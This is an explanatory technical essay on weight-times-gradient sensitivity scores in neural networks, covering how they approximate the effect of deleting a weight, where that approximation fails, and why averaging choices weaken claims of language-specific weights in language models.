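# First-order sensitivity scores as evidence for language-specific and category-specific weights in neural networks

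## Background and the argument in three steps

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic training procedure sets them, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what a single weight contributes by looking at it. A first-order sensitivity score estimates that contribution with little computation. The score is the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the network's error with respect to that weight, and it approximates how much the error would change if someone set the weight to zero.

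The score comes from pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller and faster. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces pruning research back to 1988 and lists this score, weight times gradient, among the criteria for choosing what to remove. More recently, researchers have computed the score separately for text in different languages, and some have concluded that certain weights in a language model serve only one language. That conclusion depends on three assumptions about what the score and the experiments built on it can show.

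### Weights, neurons and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each token that could come next.

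*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides a layer into two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes how much every earlier position should count for the current one, mixes information from those positions in that proportion, and adds the result to the current list. The feed-forward block multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function, and its value on a given token is its activation. Each neuron has a column in the first matrix, which determines which inputs make it active, and a row in the second matrix, which is scaled by the activation and added to the list.

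The weights are the entries of all these matrices. The smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 6.7 billion weights, usually rounded to 7 billion. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its lists are 4,096 numbers long. The paper's dimensions imply about 10,900 neurons per layer, so the whole model has 1,024 heads and about 350,000 neurons. A neuron in this design has about 12,000 weights attached to it and a head has about two million, so deleting a single weight is a far smaller intervention than deleting a neuron or a head.

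### Loss, perplexity and the gradient

The error of a language model is its next-token loss. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability one half costs 0.69 nats, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.61. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable; *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies the minimum with the entropy of the next token given its context.

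Many studies instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 12 tokens. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 12.06 on Russian for the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, which is a loss of 2.49 nats. Since each added nat multiplies perplexity by 2.72, large damage looks much larger in perplexity than in loss. A rise in perplexity from 12 to 33 adds one nat of loss, and a rise from 12 to 100,000 adds only nine.

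Perplexities in different languages are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured 4.97 for Korean and 17.08 for Spanish in the same model, but this does not mean the model is better at Korean. LLaMA's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes. A Korean syllable can therefore take up several tokens, and the later ones are probably easy to predict from the first. The test texts also differed. Comparing perplexities in the same language before and after a change to the model avoids both problems.

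The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. If the derivative for some weight is 0.5, raising that weight by 0.001 while holding all others fixed raises the loss by about 0.0005. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the model and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer, reusing the derivatives already computed for the layer above. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the function itself, and typically two to three times as much, though it needs extra memory. Estimating the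 gradient by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the model would be much slower, because n weights require n + 1 runs (*How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026). The difference is so large because the loss is a single number that depends on billions of weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that working backward takes less computation for any function with more inputs than outputs.

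### Deletion and what it costs

To delete a weight is to set it to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The deletion effect is the exact change in loss that results, which a researcher finds by running the altered model:

$$\Delta_i = L(\text{weight } i \text{ set to zero}) - L(\text{unaltered}).$$

A positive value means the model became worse. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value, so a weight whose removal helps the model gets the same score as one whose removal hurts it by the same amount.

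Researchers delete neurons and heads too. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) deletes a neuron by setting its activation to zero at almost every token position, without modifying the other neurons. Zeroing the neuron's row in the second matrix would have the same effect at every position. Researchers usually call this zero ablation or zero intervention. Ferrando and colleagues explain that an experimenter can also replace an activation with its average, its value on another input, or a value from a noisy run of the model.

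Deletion effects are exact, but measuring them takes a separate run for each weight. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and that a backward pass takes about twice as many. The backward pass takes more because it computes derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*, 2025).

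Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of deleting each weight in the 6.7-billion-weight LLaMA, using a sample of 100,000 tokens. One forward pass over the sample takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. Deleting every weight in turn takes 6.7 billion such passes, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is more than 200 times the roughly 4 × 10²² operations it took to train the model on a trillion tokens. Even with a sample of 450 tokens, roughly a page of text, the deletions would take as many operations as the training. By contrast, one forward and one backward pass over all 100,000 tokens together take 4 × 10¹⁵ operations and give the derivative for every weight.

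Touvron and colleagues report training their largest model at 380 tokens per second on each graphics processor (GPU), which works out to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the options compare as follows.

| Computation on 100,000 tokens | Altered models to run | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each attention head in turn | 1,024 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 hours |
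| Delete each neuron in turn | about 350,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 5 weeks |
| Delete each weight in turn | 6.7 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 years |
| Compute the gradient for all weights | none | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 27 seconds |

Starting each run at the layer that holds the deleted weight would save about half the computing time. Newer chips would save more, but far less than the factor of two billion between the last two rows. Exact deletion one at a time is therefore feasible for heads but not for single weights. Each further language also adds another round of runs. Zhang and colleagues say they use the first-order score because exact deletion would take too long.

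### Input categories and the reasons for studying them

An input category is a class of inputs, such as Russian text, for which a researcher computes the loss separately. The network uses the same weights for every category, so each weight has a separate gradient, first-order score and deletion effect for each one.

Languages are the main case because they are easy to tell apart and one model handles dozens of them despite very unequal training. In the published figures for LLaMA-2, which *MEXA* (2024) reproduces, English made up 89.70% of the training text, while Russian, Chinese and Spanish made up 0.13% each. The model was trained on almost 700 times as much English as Russian, which raises the question of whether its Russian depends on weights specific to Russian or mostly on the weights it uses for English.

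Other studies divide the inputs differently. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compares English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, and separately compares academic subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares spoken questions with transcripts of the same questions.

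Such pairing matters because two bodies of text usually differ in more than the property the category is named for. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, using the size of each neuron's contribution rather than the first-order score. They also varied the format within a category. The top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free-form text on the same kind of content overlapped by 35% on average, whereas those for two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% to 67%. A set of neurons found with Chinese exam questions may therefore reflect the exam format as much as the language.

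Researchers look for category-specific weights partly to understand how a model organises what it has learned. For example, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) scores every weight for Chinese, English and French with a variant of weight times gradient, as part of a comparison between language models and the brain.

A more practical reason to identify such weights is that further training on a new language or a new kind of input tends to damage a model's existing abilities. If engineers knew which weights those abilities depended on, they could protect them. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) adapted English-centred models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They scored the weights on 500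 English examples, using weight size times input activation, and froze the higher-scoring half of the columns in each matrix. In the 7-billion-weight model, performance on English tasks fell by 3.4% on average, compared with 20.3% when they let every weight change.

Wang and colleagues did something similar with the first-order score itself. Ordinary training on speech lowered an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on one set of written questions from 58.7% to 55.7%. When they slowed the training of the layers with the highest scores on text, accuracy fell only to 57.6%.

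Knowing which weights matter for which abilities would help engineers make models smaller, since they could keep the weights that matter for chosen abilities and drop others. It could also help developers remove unwanted knowledge. If a dangerous subject had its own weights, they could delete those weights and leave the rest of the model intact. This use needs the strongest evidence, because it works only if the weights serve that subject and little else.

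### The three premises

The argument from first-order scores to specialised weights has three premises.

1. The first-order score of a single weight approximates its deletion effect.
2. The damage done by deleting a high-scoring set of weights shows what that set does.
3. Damage confined to one input category shows that the deleted weights are specialised for that category.

Premise 1 concerns calculus and measurement. The gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in a weight, whereas deletion sets the weight to zero. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. both define a weight's importance as the absolute change in loss when it is deleted, but then compute the first-order score instead.

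Premise 2 extends the argument from single weights to large sets, and from a change in loss to a claim about function. Researchers rank the weights by score and delete the top few percent together. When Wang and colleagues deleted the top 3% in their 8-billion-weight model, its perplexity on written input rose from 3.12 to about 260,000. Deleting the bottom 3% raised it to 3.19, and a random 3% to 5.47. They concluded that the score reliably identifies the weights critical to the model's linguistic functions.

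Premise 3 concerns the comparison between categories. A researcher finds a high-scoring set of weights for each category, deletes one set at a time, and measures the loss on every category after each deletion. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) uses the premise to test how accurately its own measure identifies neurons for particular programming languages. The identification counts as good if performance drops sharply in the target language and hardly at all in the others. Zhang and colleagues reasoned in the same way about natural languages when they reported separate regions for individual languages in LLaMA-2. Calling such weights specialised is a claim about how the intact network works, not only about the effect of deleting them. It means that the weights do something for Russian, say, that they do not do for Arabic or Spanish.

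## The first-order score and what it measures

The first-order score comes from a Taylor expansion, which uses a function's value and derivatives at one point to estimate its value at another. Here the first point is the trained model, and the second is the same model with one weight set to zero.

### Deriving the score

Take one weight with trained value w and hold all the others fixed, so that the loss L depends on this weight alone. Let g be its gradient and h its curvature, the second derivative of the loss, which measures how fast the slope changes as the weight moves. If the weight changes by d, the loss becomes

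$$L(w+d) = L(w) + g\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,d^2 + \cdots,$$

where the remaining terms contain third and higher powers of d. Deletion moves the weight from w to 0, so d = −w, and the deletion effect is

$$\Delta = L(0) - L(w) = -g\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,w^2 - \cdots.$$

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, approximate the change in loss from deleting a weight w with a second-order expansion. The first-order estimate keeps only the term −gw, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The first-order score is the absolute value of that estimate, |gw|. The gradient is in nats per unit of weight, so the score is in nats, like the change in loss.

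Training moves a weight against its gradient, so the sign of −gw shows whether the next training step would move the weight away from zero or toward it. If w and g have opposite signs, the step would move the weight away from zero. Deletion moves it the other way, so the estimate is positive and predicts a higher loss. If w and g have the same sign, the step would move the weight toward zero, as deletion does, so the estimate is negative and predicts a lower loss.

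The neglected terms add up to ½h(ξ)w², where h(ξ) is the curvature at some point ξ between 0 and w. The error of the estimate therefore grows with the square of the weight and depends on curvature that cannot be determined from the gradient at w. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, write the remainder in this form and then drop it, mainly because it would take too much computation. They also expect it to be smaller in networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

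Zhang and colleagues instead describe the expansion as one around zero, where the weight has been removed. In that case, g would be the slope at zero, and finding it would take a separate backward pass through a model without that weight. Doing this for every weight would require the computation that the approximation avoids. But they use the gradient from ordinary backpropagation, which is the slope at the trained value, so their formula, |gw|, is correct for an expansion around that value. The slip affects only the notation. Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 paper has similar wording.

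### An example with one weight

Suppose the loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 1.9)^2$$

and training has stopped at w = 2, slightly past the minimum at 1.9. The gradient is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, so the first-order score is 0.2. Weight and gradient are both positive, so the first-order term predicts that deletion lowers the loss by 0.2.

In fact the loss rises from 0.005 to 1.805, an increase of 1.8. The estimate has the wrong sign, and its magnitude is too small by a factor of nine. Adding the second-order term corrects the estimate. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so ½hw² is 2, and −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. The match is exact because this loss has no nonzero third or higher derivatives.

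A literal expansion around zero would use the slope there, −1.9, and predict a rise of 3.8. For any quadratic loss, the true effect is midway between the two estimates, which here are −0.2 and 3.8, so the true rise is 1.8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on where one takes the gradient, even though the formula looks the same.

Small shifts in the trained value change the score far more than they change the deletion effect. If training had stopped at exactly 1.9, the gradient and the score would both be zero, but deletion would still raise the loss by 1.805. If it had stopped at 1.8, the first-order term would predict a rise of 0.18, against an actual rise of 1.8. Deleting the weight raises the loss by about the same amount in all three cases, while the score varies with the small distance between the weight and the minimum.

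For a quadratic loss with positive curvature, the weight sits |g|/h away from the value that minimises the loss, which is 0.1 in the example. The curvature term is larger than the first-order term whenever the weight's magnitude is more than twice that distance. The first-order term is therefore a poor estimate for a fairly large weight that training has brought close to its best value.

### What the absolute value hides

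The first-order score discards the sign of the predicted change in loss. The reasons given for this come from work on pruning. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared two ways of ranking units by the exact effect of deleting them. The signed version favours removing units whose absence lowers the loss, while the absolute version penalises a change in either direction. They found that pruning by the absolute change gave better accuracy.

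Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) defend the absolute value on other grounds in *SNIP*, a method that prunes a network before training it. They argue that a connection with a strong effect in either direction has to stay so that training can adjust it. This is reasonable for a network that is about to be trained, but it has little bearing on a finished model, where a researcher wants to know what a weight already does.

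Weights and units that make a model worse are common enough to matter. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals caused a statistically significant change in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and four of those improved it. The gains were small, between 0.15 and 0.24 points from a starting score of 36.05, but the four losses were not much larger.

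Losing the sign weakens a claim about languages, because a set of "Russian weights" chosen by score can contain both weights that seem to help with Russian and weights that seem to interfere with it.

### The score as the derivative of a gate

The same quantity appears if one attaches a gate to the weight, a multiplier c that is fixed at 1. The network then uses cw where it used w before. Setting c to 0 deletes the weight, and by the chain rule

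$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\right|_{c=1} = g\,w.$$

The first-order estimate of the deletion effect is minus this derivative, because deletion lowers the gate by 1.

Mozer and Smolensky introduced this construction in *Skeletonization* (1988) for whole units, such as neurons. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. To avoid a separate pass through the training data for every unit, they took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate at 1 and assumed that it stayed roughly constant down to 0. The gate is, in their words, "just a bit of notational convenience" and doesn't have to be added to the network.

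Lee and colleagues put a gate on every connection and take the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to each gate. They divide this by the sum over all connections, which does not alter the ranking, and call the result the connection sensitivity. They warn against confusing the gate's derivative with the weight's gradient, since the first describes a multiplicative change to the weight and the second an additive one.

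A gate can also multiply an activation. The signed score of a neuron with activation a at some token position is a times the derivative of the loss with respect to a. The neuron's score for a whole text is the absolute value of the sum of these products over positions. A head produces a list of numbers at each position, so the sum for a head runs over those numbers as well as over positions. Michel and colleagues define head importance this way and note that it matches the criterion Molchanov and colleagues applied in 2016 to feature maps, the units of image networks. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies the method, with next-token loss, to a language model with 66 billion weights.

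The derivation also works for quantities other than the loss. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) replaces the loss with the activation of a chosen feature in an image network to look for the weights that feature depends on.

Scores for units and scores for weights are closely related. Multiplying a neuron's activation by c has the same effect as multiplying every weight in its row of the second feed-forward matrix by c. The gate derivative for the neuron is therefore the sum of weight times gradient over that row. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, use the matching identity for the weights that feed a unit, and compare two ways to score the group:

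$$\Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_s (g_s w_s)^2.$$

Two formulas score a group of weights using the product of each weight and its gradient. The first, the squared gate derivative, adds the products and squares the sum, so positive and negative contributions cancel. The second squares each product before adding. Two weights with products of 0.3 and −0.3 therefore score 0 by the first formula and 0.18 by the second. The score of 0 is a correct first-order estimate of the effect of deleting both weights together. But Molchanov and colleagues found that for large groups the first formula correlated very weakly with measured importance, because average gradients tend toward zero as training converges.

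In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on how much the loss increases when a set of heads is removed. The limit is the sum of the heads' scores plus a curvature term that grows with the squared size of their outputs. They argue that the scores usually make up most of the limit when the network normalises its activations in the standard way. If so, low-scoring heads are fairly safe to prune. The limit does not show that high-scoring heads matter, since removing one may still be harmless.

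### Weight times gradient as sensitivity to relative change

The gate view suggests that the score measures how the loss responds when a weight changes by a given percentage. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) makes this precise. It defines a weight's score as −gw, keeping the sign, and proves three theorems about it.

The first concerns logarithmic coordinates. Let u = log|w| for a weight that is not zero. Then w is either eᵘ or −eᵘ, and in both cases its derivative with respect to u is w itself. By the chain rule,

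$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = g\,w.$$

Weight times gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to u = log |w|, the logarithm of the weight's size. A fixed step in u multiplies large and small weights by the same factor.

The second theorem covers changes to many weights at once. If each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ(1 + εᵢ), the loss changes by

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, g_i w_i + O(\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2).$$

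The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the relative changes. Halving all the changes halves the first-order part and cuts the error to about a quarter, so small enough changes make the estimate as accurate as needed.

The third theorem describes the small rescaling of the weights that most increases the loss. Among relative changes εᵢ with Euclidean norm r, the largest first-order rise in loss is r times the Euclidean norm of the scores. This rise occurs when each εᵢ is proportional to gᵢwᵢ, so weights with higher scores undergo larger relative changes.

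Deletion is a relative change of minus 100%, so none of these theorems makes the estimate accurate for it. In logarithmic coordinates the problem is starker, because log|w| goes to minus infinity as w goes to zero and deletion is an infinitely long step. The example with one weight shows how the estimate fails as the change grows:

| Reduction in the weight | New value | First-order estimate | Actual change in loss |
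|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | −0.002 | −0.0018 |
| 5% | 1.90 | −0.010 | −0.0050 |
| 10% | 1.80 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −0.100 | +0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.200 | +1.8 |

The estimate is good at 1%, is double the true value at 5%, and has the wrong sign beyond 10%. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from w to zero would give the exact answer. This is the idea behind a method called integrated gradients.

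Datta and colleagues suggest that the theorems help explain why deleting the highest-scoring weights ruins a model. This is plausible, but it assumes that the loss keeps behaving as it does near the trained values when those weights are moved all the way to zero. Their masking experiments are separate evidence of the damage, which the theorems do not predict.

The relative view shows one strength of the score, which is that it stays the same when weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. If every weight entering a ReLU neuron doubles and every weight leaving it halves, the network computes the same function. Each weight and its gradient change by inverse factors, so their product stays the same. A score based on size alone or gradient alone would change.

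### How other scores rank the same weights

Several other quantities are also called importance or sensitivity, and they can produce very different rankings, as in the example below with invented weights. The deletion effects assume a quadratic loss, and F is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient over individual examples.

| Weight | Value w | Gradient g | Curvature h | F | First-order score | ½hw² | Deletion effect |
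|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Ranking by weight magnitude, |w|, puts A first. Magnitude requires no data, so it cannot distinguish languages, since a weight has the same size whichever text the model reads. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* points out that ranking by magnitude amounts to assuming equal curvature for all weights. In the table, A has the lowest curvature of the five weights, and deleting it has little effect.

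The bare gradient, |g|, ranks B first. The loss is steep in B, but B is already so close to zero that deleting it barely changes its value. The gradient measures how much adding a small fixed amount to a weight changes the loss, which is useful to know before training the model further.

Multiplying by the weight corrects for this, and the first-order score ranks C first. The correction doesn't affect how one weight's scores compare across languages. The weight has the same value for Russian and English, so the ratio of its two scores equals the ratio of its two gradients. Its size therefore affects its rank within each language, but not which language gives it the higher score.

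The score ½hw² ranks D first, and deleting D does the most harm. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, uses this score and drops the first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The score fails where the gradient is not zero. It ranks C fourth, although deleting C does the second most harm.

The first-order term can be nonzero for an individual language because a minimum of the total training loss need not be a minimum of the loss on each language. At a minimum, the gradients for the separate languages, each multiplied by that language's share of the training text, add up to zero. If a model were trained to an exact minimum on only English and Russian, with 690 times as much English, the average gradient on Russian would be 690 times as large as on English for every weight, with the opposite sign. Every weight would score 690 times higher on Russian, and the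 ranking of the weights would be the same for both languages. Real models are trained on many kinds of text and stop short of a minimum, so this relation does not hold exactly. But a high score for a rare language can still reflect how much training traded a higher loss on that language for a lower loss on others, as well as how much the model uses the weight for that language.

Fisher information, F, ranks E first because it squares the gradient for each example before adding. E's gradients are positive for some examples and negative for others, and average to zero, but their squares do not cancel. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of F. The standard version uses outputs sampled from the model's own predictions, and the "empirical" version uses the actual outputs in the data. Most work on importance uses the empirical version because it takes less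 computation.

F ignores the size of the weight, so Theis and colleagues prune by ½Fw², which again ranks D first. When a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, Fisher information equals the curvature, so their score agrees with that of Le Cun and colleagues but requires no second derivatives. When they added the signed first-order term, pruning got worse.

### From 1988 to language models

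The first-order term appeared in the earliest pruning work, disappeared for most of the next three decades, and then returned in a slightly different form. Mozer and Smolensky had already found that it could rank inputs usefully even when its estimate of their relevance was badly wrong. In one test, they trained small networks with four inputs. Only the first was necessary, but two others were correlated with the correct output. The connection strengths followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, so only the necessary input stood out. However, the exact relevance of that input was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate.

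Mozer and Smolensky's second test revealed a problem that also affects language models. The network had one hidden unit for a general rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another for the single exception. With the usual squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, although the rule unit matters more. The gradient of a squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, and the exception had the largest remaining error because the network had learned it last. Mozer and Smolensky switched to the absolute error, whose gradient does not shrink in this way, and obtained 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

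First-order scores based on next-token loss can also understate how much a weight matters for tokens the model predicts confidently. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. When p is close to 1, this derivative is nearly zero, so the token adds little to any weight's gradient, even if the prediction depends on that weight. The scores therefore mostly reflect tokens on which the model still makes sizeable errors.

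Le Cun and colleagues scored single weights instead of units in 1989. Their digit-reading network had about 2,600 weights, so the full table of second derivatives of the loss would have had some 6.5 million entries. They kept only the second derivative with respect to each weight alone. This assumes that deleting several weights together does as much damage as the sum of deleting each one separately. They also assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the loss was nearly quadratic. Their predictions agreed well with the measured error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%.

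Hassibi and Stork rejected the first of these simplifications in 1992. In every problem they studied, the second derivatives that link different weights were large. Their method uses all the second derivatives and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. On a nine-weight network, it deleted a weight that left the task solvable in every trial, while magnitude-based pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted one that the network could not solve the task without, even after retraining.

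Second derivatives became harder to compute as networks grew. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues returned to the first-order term, reporting that their version of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute scores as the first-order method. They accepted that the signed term averages to zero at the end of training, so they took its absolute value for each example before averaging, which kept positive and negative values from cancelling. In 2019 they applied the idea directly to weights, using the square of weight times gradient as the score.

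Zhang and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the formula they apply to LLaMA-2, but they use the absolute value instead of the square. The two versions rank the weights identically for a single gradient, but the rankings can differ when researchers sum scores over many batches of text.

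## Averaging the score over a body of text

A weight's score for Russian is an average over a sample of Russian text. The product of weight and gradient can be positive on one sentence and negative on the next, so the result depends on whether a researcher takes the absolute value before or after averaging. The formula |gw| does not specify the order.

### Three ways to average

Let $s_k = w\,g_k$ be the signed product on sentence k, where $g_k$ is the gradient of that sentence's loss. Suppose a sample has only two sentences, with products of +3 and −3. The three usual scores then disagree:

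| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-mean | $\left\lvert \frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k \right\rvert$ | 0 |
| Mean-absolute | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lvert s_k \rvert$ | 3 |
| Mean-square | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k^2$ | 9 |

To first order, deleting this weight lowers the loss by 3 on the first sentence and raises it by 3 on the second. The average loss stays the same, so 0 is the correct first-order estimate for the whole sample. The mean-absolute score of 3 is the average size of the change per sentence, regardless of direction.

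Perplexity depends on the average loss, so only the absolute-mean score estimates a change in perplexity. A weight can have a high mean-absolute score on Russian even if its estimated effect on Russian perplexity is zero, because positive and negative scores on different examples can cancel when averaged. Many pruning researchers still take the absolute value before averaging to prevent this cancellation. Michel and colleagues call this step "crucial" for their head scores.

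A mean-absolute score also depends on whether the absolute value is taken per token or per sentence. The loss on a sentence is an average over its tokens, so token contributions of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. The score over single tokens is therefore at least as high as the score over sentences of equal length, and usually higher.

### Batch size and Fisher information

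Training software usually returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples, so a researcher who takes the absolute value of each batch's score has already averaged the signed scores within the batch. The result is the mean-absolute score if each batch holds one sentence, and the absolute-mean score if one batch holds the whole sample. Batch sizes between these extremes give a score somewhere between the two.

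For squared scores the effect has a simple formula. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that the variance of a gradient averaged over b independent examples is 1/b times the variance for one example. If the signed products have mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared score of a batch is

$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

Changing only the batch size can reverse the ranking of two weights. Suppose weight X has a product of +3 on half of all sentences and −3 on the other half, while weight Y has a product of +1 on every sentence. With single sentences, X scores 9 and Y scores 1. With batches of nine they tie, and with batches of 256, X scores 0.035 while Y still scores 1.

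When each gradient is computed on a single example, the mean-square score is w²F, where F is the empirical Fisher information. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) uses a score of this form and notes that it requires a separate gradient for every example. The score w²F is twice the second-order estimate ½Fw² used by Theis and colleagues, so the two rank weights identically. The mean-square score therefore behaves like a curvature-based score wherever F is close to the curvature, even though each term is the square of a first-order estimate.

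Researchers often square the combined gradient of a batch instead of squaring each example's gradient. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) examined a method that uses Fisher information to protect weights from later training. He found that popular software libraries use the batch shortcut, probably because PyTorch, which they are built on, does not readily give separate gradients. In his tests with batches of 128, this version needed a protection setting orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did, which is consistent with averaging having removed most of the squared gradient. After tuning, the batched version reached 83.4% accuracy on a sequence of image tasks, about the same as the 83.3% for empirical Fisher information computed from single examples. The exact calculation, which averages over all possible labels, reached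 84.9%.

Retuning can correct a change of scale but not a change of ranking like the one between X and Y. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) removes the bias by subtracting a suitable multiple of a second batch's gradient before squaring, so that the mean and the noise shrink by the same factor. The result is proportional to the empirical Fisher information on average, but the method requires twice as many passes.

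The correction is unnecessary if the labels come from the model's own predictions. The expected gradient is then zero for every input, so μ is zero and batch size changes all scores by the same factor on average. Li and colleagues point out that this does not hold for the empirical version.

### Why two languages can have the same ranking

The absolute-mean score has a more serious problem at the end of training. In the example of a model trained on English and Russian, the score ranks the weights identically for both languages, which follows from a general condition.

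If language c makes up a share $p_c$ of the training text, the balance between the languages' gradients at a minimum is, for every weight,

$$\sum_c p_c\,g_c = 0.$$

With two languages, $g_2 = -(p_1/p_2)\,g_1$. Multiplying by the weight and taking absolute values gives

$$|g_2 w| = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\,|g_1 w|.$$

The factor $p_1/p_2$ is the same for every weight, so both languages have the same top 1% of weights, and subtracting one set from the other leaves none.

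With 90% English and 10% Russian, the factor is 9. The products below are invented, but they satisfy the condition:

| Weight | Signed product, English | Signed product, Russian | Score, English | Score, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | −0.180 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| B | −0.010 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.004 | −0.036 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Weights A and B are the top half for both languages. Every weight scores nine times higher on Russian only because of the composition of the training text, so the ratio is not evidence that the model depends more on these weights for Russian.

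The signs contain the information that the scores lose. To first order, deleting A raises the loss on Russian by 0.18 and lowers the loss on English by 0.02, while deleting B lowers the loss on Russian and raises it on English. At the minimum, the value of each weight is a compromise between the two languages, and the sign shows which language's loss would fall if the weight moved toward zero. The signs are therefore useful for studying competition between languages, but they do not show that either language has weights of its own.

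The result also applies when one language is compared with the rest of the training text, provided the sample of the rest has the same mix as the training text. Russian makes up 0.13% of LLaMA-2's training text, so every weight would score about 770 times higher on Russian than on the rest.

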